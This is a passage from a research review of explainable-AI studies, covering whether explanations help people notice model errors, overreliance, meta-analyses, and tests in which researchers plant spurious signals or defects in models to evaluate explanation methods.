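| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved all four models, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. The largest gain, which brought one model to 51.9%, is the least certain because that model's results had a standard deviation of 16 points. Changing the weights without adding images did slightly better for that model, at 55.6%.

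Six computer science graduate students chose the concepts to delete, each in one session covering all four combinations. In the instructions, the researchers explained spurious signals, using the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow around them, and asked the students to flag concepts of this kind. The researchers had also deliberately included some likely spurious concepts among the words. Two students reviewed each trained model. They agreed on 98% of patches for birds and 82% for cats and dogs, but on only 51% and 45% of words, respectively.

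GPT-3.5, an old language model, did about as well as the students at choosing which words to delete. Its choices gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs. The task takes little expertise, such as knowing that a beach is not part of a bird. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5's choices on two more datasets. On CelebA, where models predict hair colour and gender is the spurious signal, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, a set of skin lesion images, the model's score rose from 39 to 58, where guessing would give 50.

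### Corrections from people who know the defect

These benchmarks mostly test only one of the four steps in correcting an error, making the change. Ross and colleagues marked exactly the grey squares they had added. CAIPI's simulated users marked every irrelevant feature in an explanation without error. The students who used CBDebug made their own choices, but they knew what kind of defect to look for.

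The results therefore show how much a good correction can achieve, and real corrections would probably achieve less. Teso and colleagues warn that a wrong correction to an explanation can do more damage than a wrong label, because the correction conveys more information. They say that many studies simulate users because experiments with people take a lot of work, including building software that responds quickly to feedback.

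The benchmarks also don't show that the explanations were necessary. Someone who already knows that grey squares mislead a network can paint over them without looking at an explanation. To test whether explanations help, an experiment would have to give people a model that relies on a spurious signal they don't know about, and compare those who see explanations with those who don't.

### How selected examples can mislead

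A user can't look at the explanation of every prediction, so a program like CAIPI selects which examples to show her. It usually selects those with uncertain predictions, which leaves out high-confidence mistakes. Even if each explanation is sound, together they can make the model look better than it is. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call this *narrative bias* and measure it as the model's performance on the examples shown minus its performance overall.

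The demonstration used 100 red points in 25 clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. Even after 140 queries, the program was still selecting points near the red clusters it had already found and none near the others. Its F1 score averaged 0.52 on test data but was 0.34 higher on the examples it selected to show.

On 15 ordinary datasets, the same program's questions usually made it look worse than it was, because they were about difficult cases. The questions made it look better than it was on all 15 after the researchers created confident mistakes by changing the labels of 10 out of 100 clusters in each dataset and giving those examples 25 times the usual weight. This second bias is therefore a risk for models with serious blind spots and may not affect others.

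As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues summarise the whole model in a short set of rules, usually 5 to 30, and let the user look for examples that break them. On the red and blue points, this raised the average F1 score to 0.70. The rules only approximate the model, and reading them takes more effort than answering the program's questions. The simulated user again knew the right answers, and it chose one of the worst rules about 90% of the time. Making it less attentive did not make the results much worse on three datasets, and improved them on one of the three.

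## Experiments on noticing a wrong prediction

People who can only accept or override a model's predictions have to notice a mistake to prevent it. In experiments, showing people how a model works has mostly done little to help them notice its mistakes, and has sometimes led them to miss more.

### The flat with three bathrooms

In four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate the sale prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its floor area, its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its distance from the subway. The team varied two things about the model. It used either all eight facts or only bathrooms and floor area, and it was either "clear", with its weights on the screen, or a black box. The two-feature model was a short sum:

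price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. One such flat had sold for $849,000.

The eight-feature model gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights as the two-feature model did and added six more features. The team rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose flats for which the two models then gave the same price. All four groups therefore saw the same predictions for the same flats, apart from that exception, and differed only in how the model was presented. Everyone could see the inputs, so the design isolates the benefit of seeing the formula, which the example of the loan applicant's printed sum could not do.

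The model's weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. To exploit this, the team invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. The team also used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. The eight-feature model's price was about $90,000 lower, and this was the only flat with such a gap between the models.

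The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. All participants first estimated the prices of ten ordinary flats and saw the real price after each estimate. For each of twelve new flats, people with a model then guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The two unusual flats always came last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

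People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, people's adjustments made their estimates less accurate, so they would have done better to follow the model.

On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. From Rudin's argument for interpretable models, one would expect the opposite. The gap was small, though. Calculated from the published test statistics, it was about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, on a prediction of $1.5 million.

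The evidence from the two-bathroom flat is less consistent. The clear and black-box groups departed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, though the clear groups' estimates were further from the sale price. But people with any version of the model did worse on this flat than people with no model. People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they see on the screen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

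The team repeated the experiment with 750 new participants to test whether people had deferred to the model because New York prices were unfamiliar. They divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American prices, and the results were much the same. On the three-bathroom flat, the gap between the clear and black-box groups was about $6,700, or a third of a standard deviation, on a prediction of roughly $150,000.

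### When the gap disappeared

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they knew that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The team measured how far each person moved towards the model with a quantity called the weight of advice,

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *u*₂ is the final one and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who values the three-bathroom flat at $900,000, sees the model's $1.5 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a third of the way.

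People relied no more on the clear two-feature model than on the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" also made no difference. This time, people who could see the model's weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom flat about as much as people who couldn't.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model. It included the same three-bathroom flat and a second one of 350 square feet, which the formula values at $1.14 million. With each of these flats, half the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people who could see the weights again corrected both prices less than the black-box group did. With it, people corrected the prices more, and the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly.

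### Testing the information-overload account

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the clear display caused information overload. People had more numbers to look at, so they were less likely to notice that the flat was odd. This fits the third experiment, in which people had to think about each flat before they saw any weights, and the fourth, in which a message pointed out the oddity.

The team thinks that anchoring contributed too. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimates with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the weights had guessed the prediction accurately, so the number on their screen was much too high a price. Those with a black box had assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had guessed below its actual prediction. Their mistaken picture of the model may therefore have led them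 to a more sensible price. This counts somewhat against the argument that people need an accurate mental model to correct a system, although that argument is mainly about repairing systems, which nobody did in these experiments.

Anchoring on these guesses can't fully explain the gap. In the fourth experiment, nobody guessed the model's prediction, but the gap still appeared without the message.

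The overload explanation also has weaknesses. If extra numbers distract people, showing eight weights should do more harm than showing two. None of the first three experiments found this difference to be significant on the three-bathroom flat, although the first came close. On ordinary flats, people with the clear eight-feature model did do worst, both at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices. But the team looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

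In the fourth experiment, the clear display contained only two weights and a constant, which seems too little information to overload people. They may instead have checked the sum, found that it was correct and taken this as a sign that the price was right. The red message would counter either problem, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

The effect of the message is also less certain than it looks, because the team tested for a gap separately with and without it. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the message shrank the gap for the larger flat, but the change for the smaller flat could easily be due to chance.

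The team proposes three remedies: warn users about unusual cases, ask them for their own estimate first, and hide the weights until they ask to see them. The warnings in the experiment were always right because the researchers had invented the unusual flats. A real system would need a second model to detect unusual cases, and it would miss some of them and flag some ordinary cases by mistake.

Readable weights can still help people find errors. The researchers could design the three-bathroom flat because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for a bathroom. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Someone trying to find a model's weak points can use the formula to decide where to look, which is a different task from judging one flat after another.

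### Working out a model's output by hand

To check a score such as the loan applicant's, a person must be able to do the calculation. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this ability in 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked out the yes-or-no output of three models. The first was a decision tree, drawn as a flow chart, and the second was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The third was a neural network with three units in its middle layer. For the regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet one step at a time.

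The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. This time people had no blanks to fill in, so they had to reason from their earlier work.

| Model | First output right | Output after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so those results overstate people's ability. If everyone who couldn't do the first calculation guessed, only about 54% of people could work out the decision tree's output, and about 27% could work out the logistic regression's. Some people spent more than half an hour on the neural network, which few would do outside a paid study.

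Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about what would change it, which takes both of the skills they tested. Of the three models, the logistic regression is the closest to a points score, though whole-number points would be easier to work with than weights such as −0.09. Even a formula that fits on one page may be too hard for many of the people it affects to calculate. Those who get the sum wrong may also report errors that don't exist.

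The people with the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they missed more of the error in the price of the three-bathroom flat.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation may not help people understand why an output is wrong, even when they know that it is. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that a neural network had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the network's wrong one from five options. Some also saw heat maps, made by three methods, of the parts of the image that most influenced the network's output.

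The heat maps made people less accurate. In the first experiment they chose the right option 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without. In the second, which used different workers for the two conditions, the figures were 63% and 73%.

The researchers also sorted the errors by probable cause. One group contained mistakes probably caused by the background, such as labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when there was no curtain. Showing a map of where the network found its evidence lowered accuracy on these mistakes from 75% to 54% in the first experiment and from 59% to 41% in the second, although such a map should be most useful for them. These figures are based on fewer than 30 images per experiment.

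This tested whether workers could find a cause, since they didn't have to notice that anything was wrong. It may also have favoured workers without maps. The four other options were random labels from a list of 1,000, so a worker could often succeed by choosing the object that looked most like the one in the photograph. The maps may have distracted workers from that strategy without giving them a better one.

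Explanations that show similar examples can make wrong predictions seem more correct. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), 349 people rated how correct a network's readings of handwritten digits were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw the three training images that the network represented most similarly to the digit, while others saw unrelated digits. People shown the similar images rated wrong readings as more correct, at 1.82 compared with 1.62 in one experiment and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the other. Ratings of correct readings hardly changed.

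In one case the network classified a 6 as a 0, and the explanation showed training images labelled 0 that looked like a 6. These images helped explain the mistake, but they also made it look reasonable. A faithful explanation can therefore make an error harder to reject. The harm was limited because people could read the digits themselves and gave the wrong classifications low ratings with or without the explanation.

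People who don't know the digits depend much more on the examples. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested 98 English speakers on digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Half the participants saw the training images closest to the digit being classified. The other half saw typical images of whichever digit the network had named, which should make the test digit look out of place if the network is wrong. To find typical images, the researchers combined all the training images of each digit into a median image, then chose the images that differed least from it in the regions that matter most for recognising the digit.

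Participants judged 36 readings, half of them wrong. The group that saw typical images rated the wrong readings 2.49 out of 5, and the group that saw the closest images rated them 2.83. Their ratings of correct readings were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35, so typical images had not made people more suspicious of all readings. The group with typical images also judged more readings correctly, 70% compared with 65%, and took about 13 seconds per reading compared with 16.

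This is encouraging because the improvement was mainly on the wrong readings, where it was needed. But everyone saw examples of some kind, and the closest images had made errors more convincing in the earlier study. The typical images may therefore only have avoided that harm, and might be no better than a prediction shown without examples.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

If explanations make people accept more of a system's advice, their accuracy will rise whenever the system is much better than they are, even if they notice none of its errors. Suppose a person is right 51% of the time and a system 87%. If she accepts its advice at random in half of all cases, she will be right 69% of the time. If an explanation leads her to accept it in 80% of cases, she will be right about 80% of the time, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

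Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in many earlier studies that credited explanations with helping people, the system alone was more accurate than people using its advice. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with explained advice 74.6% and the system alone 87.0%.

Their own experiments, with 1,626 people, used cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive and to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. All the participants with AI help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. Experts wrote some of the explanations, so poor automatic methods can't account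 for all the results.

People and the system together did better than either alone in every version. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the system's answer and confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, this problem was smaller when the display also highlighted words that counted against the system's answer. A review might open with praise and end with a complaint, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could stop before reaching the complaint. The team then tried highlighting words for both sides only when the system was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

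### The cost of checking

Many explanations do little to make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is why so many fail to reduce *overreliance*, the acceptance of a system's output when it is wrong. Others had attributed overreliance to mental habits that people can hardly avoid, but Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as a choice about whether checking is worth the effort.

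Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, the system is wrong in one case out of five, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then earns a person an extra 2 cents per case on average, and she will do it only if that seems worth the effort. An explanation can make her more likely to check by making checking easier, but not if reading it takes as much effort as doing the task.

The team tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce overreliance when the maze was easy, which matches the earlier failures, but they did when it was hard. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

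The results support Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help with decisions when they let people verify the answer. They also show that effort and reward affect whether people do verify it. But a path through a maze is unusually easy to check. In the apartment experiments, the weights made it easier to check the model's arithmetic, which was never wrong, and gave people no new information about what a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms would sell for.

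### What the pooled results compare

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, but their findings depend on what each experiment compared. The two below measure effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that a random member of the better group scores higher than a random member of the other about 64% of the time. For a *g* of 0.1, the figure is about 53%, and if there were no difference it would be 50%.

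*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong, so it leaves out experiments on estimating prices.

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Source |
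|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| People with AI against people or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| People with explained AI against people alone | +0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | Haag |
| People with explained AI against people with unexplained AI | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | Haag |

Only the last row isolates the effect of explanations. When people given advice with an explanation do better than people given no advice, the advice itself may account for most or all of the improvement. In the apartment experiments, according to figures that Bansal and colleagues took from them, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it. But the model alone was off by $200,000, and seeing its weights had not made people more accurate, so the improvement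 is not evidence that the model's presentation helped.

The effect of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. In the comparison with unexplained AI, the effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for statements of what would have changed the output.

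Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations. Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (effect size −0.54).

One team in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection used the same set-up for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI. This fits the view that to notice an error, people mainly need their own idea of the right answer.

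The pooled results measure overall accuracy, not the share of the AI's errors that people catch. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and each case has two possible answers. Without explanations, people accept 68 of its right answers and override 10 of its 20 wrong ones, for a total of 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 72 right answers and override 8 wrong ones, for a total of 80. Their accuracy improves even though they miss more of the AI's errors. A small positive average could therefore hide the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found.

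### Whether people need feedback to learn

Perhaps most experiments give people too little chance to learn when a system goes wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers during the main task.

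The reanalysis compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse, with an effect of −0.31. When they had both, the estimated effect was +0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

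The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. No study in the collection gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The three tasks from Bansal and colleagues supplied 36 of the 98 results with feedback, and the team had chosen cases on which people and AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to be more accurate than either alone. When Berger and colleagues accounted for the original study characteristics one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same. Still, participants in Bansal's experiments who had both feedback and explanations did no better than those who saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

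People also learn from feedback only about the kinds of cases they see. Participants in the first apartment experiment learned the real prices of ten apartments before the test, but all ten had ordinary layouts. They could learn from these that the model's predictions were usually close, but not that it would add $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

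## Tests with known defects in the model

When an explanation of a real model looks strange, the user often can't tell whether the model is at fault. Researchers can avoid this by building a defect into a model. They then know what a good explanation should reveal, so they can test whether explanation methods reveal it and whether people notice. In these tests, several methods could confirm a visible defect that the user already suspected. People were much worse at finding defects that nobody had told them about.

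### Why researchers plant defects

A more obvious way to test an explanation is to delete the features it marks as important and see how far the prediction falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* how this test can mislead. In one example, a model was certain that a piece of computer code had a security flaw. Two explanation methods each ranked the words in the code by importance. Deleting the top fifth of either ranking lowered the model's certainty to about 28%, but deleting a fifth of the words at random lowered it to 12%, so random choice would score better than both methods on this test. A likely reason is that code with missing words is unlike anything the model saw in training, so its certainty can fall sharply whichever words are missing.

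They instead train the model to give a particular answer whenever a small mark appears in the input. At each stage of training, they record how likely the model is to give that answer and how much of the mark the explanation includes among the most important features. The two should rise together if the explanation is faithful. In one example, the correlation was 0.98 for a simple heat map and 0.61 for LIME, the method that CAIPI used.

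### Birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted a spurious signal in a set of photographs by pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a neural network to tell the birds from the dogs, then tested it on backgrounds without animals. It labelled 97% of them "bird" or "dog" according to the background, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. The team then made heat maps with 15 feature attribution methods. They also tested three other defects.

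| Defect | How the team created it | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious signal | Birds always had a sky background and dogs a bamboo one | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong training labels | The team swapped 10% of the labels | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much as they would with the right label |
| Damaged weights | Random numbers replaced a network's weights, starting with the final layer | With some methods, they hardly changed |
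| Unfamiliar inputs | Networks trained on other images received pictures of clothing | They often looked like maps from a network trained on clothing |

The success with the spurious signal is not entirely clear, because the scores depend on what the maps were compared with. The team scored each map's similarity to an ideal map, with 1 meaning identical, and the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. But these ideal maps were partly based on each method's own map of the empty background. Against a plain mask covering the whole background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. This mask is a strict standard, though, because a network may rely on only part of the sky.

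Heat maps, unsurprisingly, failed to reveal wrong labels. A map shows where the evidence was, and a dog is in the same part of the photograph whether it is labelled "dog" or "bird". Explanations that rank training examples by their influence on the model did better in a preliminary test, in which the team had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find 50 mislabelled images.

The result for damaged weights is more worrying. Several methods trace the output back through the network using modified rules that favour positive contributions. Their maps barely depend on the later layers, so a developer could see a sensible map from a network whose final layers contained random numbers. For the unfamiliar inputs, the maps looked alike, but the methods mostly ranked the pixels in a very different order. A computer could detect that difference more easily than a person looking at the maps.

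### Fifty-four quality testers

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use the maps by asking 54 volunteers to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The volunteers saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated the model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. One model was sound. The others were trained on random labels, had a random final layer, relied on backgrounds, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data.

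People rejected most of the defective models, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Someone who can recognise a pug can tell without a heat map that the label "Saint Bernard" is wrong. Likewise, in the experiments on overriding single predictions, people's own ability at the task mattered more than explanations.

The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps. Each breed had its own background in both the training and test photographs, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, so the model could name the breeds correctly from the background alone. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some would still have sold the model.

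Whether participants approved of the model that relied on backgrounds depended on the type of map. With two types, they gave the sound model average ratings of 3.88 and 3.77, and the defective model 2.35 and 1.98. With the third, called integrated gradients, they rated the defective model higher, at 3.05 compared with 2.81. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied primarily on predictions, but the ratings suggest that the first two types of map may have helped with this defect. This is uncertain because every participant saw maps, and the pasted backgrounds may have looked suspicious in themselves.

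### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

A developer who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds knows which images to examine. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider a harder case, in which an engineer is checking a network that a hospital is about to use to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image. If 2% of the x-rays have the tag and she looks at heat maps for 20 x-rays chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 will have the tag.

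The team planted three spurious signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand x-rays, grading knee arthritis, and naming dog breeds. The team paired each signal with a single answer, such as the tag with "pre-puberty" in the hand x-rays.

A model may not learn a signal just because it is in the training data, so the team measured how much each model relied on it. Their *spurious score* is

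P(*f*(*x* with the signal added) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*),

where *x* is an image without the signal, *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *j* is the answer that goes with the signal. Suppose a model classifies 200 untagged x-rays as something other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of these answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

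They then compared heat maps from the two kinds of model. In the table, *E* is a heat map, and its subscript identifies the model. The image *x*ₛ contains the signal, and *x*ₙ doesn't. *G* is an ideal map that highlights only the signal, and *S* is the similarity between two maps. The scores are for simple gradient maps of the hand x-rays.

| Measure | Formula | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
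|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | *S*(*E*_spurious(*x*ₛ), *G*) | The map reveals the signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | *S*(*E*_spurious(*x*ₙ), *E*_normal(*x*ₙ)) | On ordinary images, the defective model looks sound | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | *S*(*E*_normal(*x*ₛ), *E*_spurious(*x*ₛ)) | The sound model looks defective | 0.51 | 0.48 |

(Despite its name, a high score for cause for concern means that the user has little reason to worry, even though the model is defective.)

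The gradient maps were fairly good at revealing the tag in images that contained it, but poor at revealing the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it. A method called guided backpropagation had the highest score for revealing the tag (0.81), but also the highest false alarm score (0.68). Its maps were among those that had barely changed when the team replaced the weights in a network's final layers with random ones. It may highlight the tag mainly because the tag stands out in the image.

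Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of ordinary images don't alert people to an unknown signal. The scores alone don't prove this, because a similarity score of 0.37 is weak on the team's scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But maps from two sound models might also differ, and the engineer usually has no second model for comparison.

The team also tested concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses and supplies examples of. The scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but missed the blur even when the team tested for it. When the team tested only parts of the hand, such as the wrist, the scores for the defective models did not differ significantly from those for the normal one. Software that looks for concepts by dividing images into segments might spare users from guessing which concepts to test,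 but in a trial it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate models that recognise dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

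| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned about the signals and had concept scores clearly rejected the defective model. Concept scores may have helped more than heat maps because they can identify what the model relies on, which people have to work out for themselves from a heat map. The warning did not help people without explanations, who gave the defective model a median rating of 4.

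The explanations helped people who hadn't heard about the signals somewhat. They gave the defective model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among people without explanations. But a company whose staff had the doubts indicated by a 3 might still use the model. People who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their doubts did not help them tell the two models apart.

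### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Professionals with better tools and a familiar kind of data might do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then gave 11 others a model with these problems. The model used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For one of the problems, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as developers sometimes do with missing values. This created a spike in predicted income at age 38.

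Six participants worked with an additive model and its curves, and the other five worked with a black box and SHAP, a popular feature attribution method. Each participant answered questions about the parts of the model that the problems affected.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| One employer category under three different names | 1 |
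| Education included twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The two problems that most people noticed required general knowledge more than careful reading of the charts. For the other four, participants noticed a problem in 11 of 44 opportunities. Even this count may be too high, because Kaur and colleagues included any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing, and the questions told people which feature to examine. Participants were still confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

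Some people saw the spike at 38 and accepted it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched the chart and concluded that nothing was wrong. The result was bound to match, because the chart correctly showed what the model had learned from the same faulty data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw charts on which the team had switched the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanation was. They blamed the model for a fault in the chart, as one would expect from Rudin's argument about explained black boxes. The false charts did not significantly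 affect whether people thought the model was ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

The survey also compared an interpretable model with an explained black box. Participants read the interpretable model's curves more accurately and with less effort, and the false charts lowered their confidence in that model more. But they were no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data or the model. Most participants only vaguely understood either tool's charts, and just 5.6% could accurately explain the scores in the chart for a single prediction. Those with more experience of machine learning tended to be more sceptical of the model.

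The study had no group without tools, so it can't show whether the charts helped people find more problems than they would have by looking at the data. The participants were also in an unusual position, because they hadn't collected the data or built the model.

### Asking a chatbot where the model is weak

Since people misread charts, a chatbot that answers questions about them might help. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with 42 people who had experience of making business decisions. The study used an additive model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The researchers weakened it by training it on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as predicted demand rising in high winds.

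All participants saw the model's curves and knew that it was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the correct answer after each one. During practice, some could ask a language-model chatbot for help, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants then made predictions without help and answered eight multiple-choice questions about where the model was most wrong.

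People chose the right range of values 34% of the time after using the chatbot and 31% after using the fixed list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random guessing among the six options would be right 17% of the time. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, people knew where the weakness was in about a fifth of cases.

Participants' predictions were better than this suggests, with an average error of 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model on the same cases. But people know from everyday life that few cyclists go out in strong wind, and participants had also learned from the practice cases. Every participant had both curves and feedback, so the study cannot show whether either improved their predictions. Kruschel and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and plan to add groups with a black box and with no assistance. They also found that participants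 made little use of the help they had, so the study mainly tested the effect of offering a chatbot rather than the effect of a thorough conversation with one.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known success involved a fault that nobody had planted. Pneumonia models gave a lower risk of death to patients with asthma, most of whom had gone straight to intensive care. An American project found this in the 1990s while trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the project's methods produced readable rules, one of which showed the asthma pattern.

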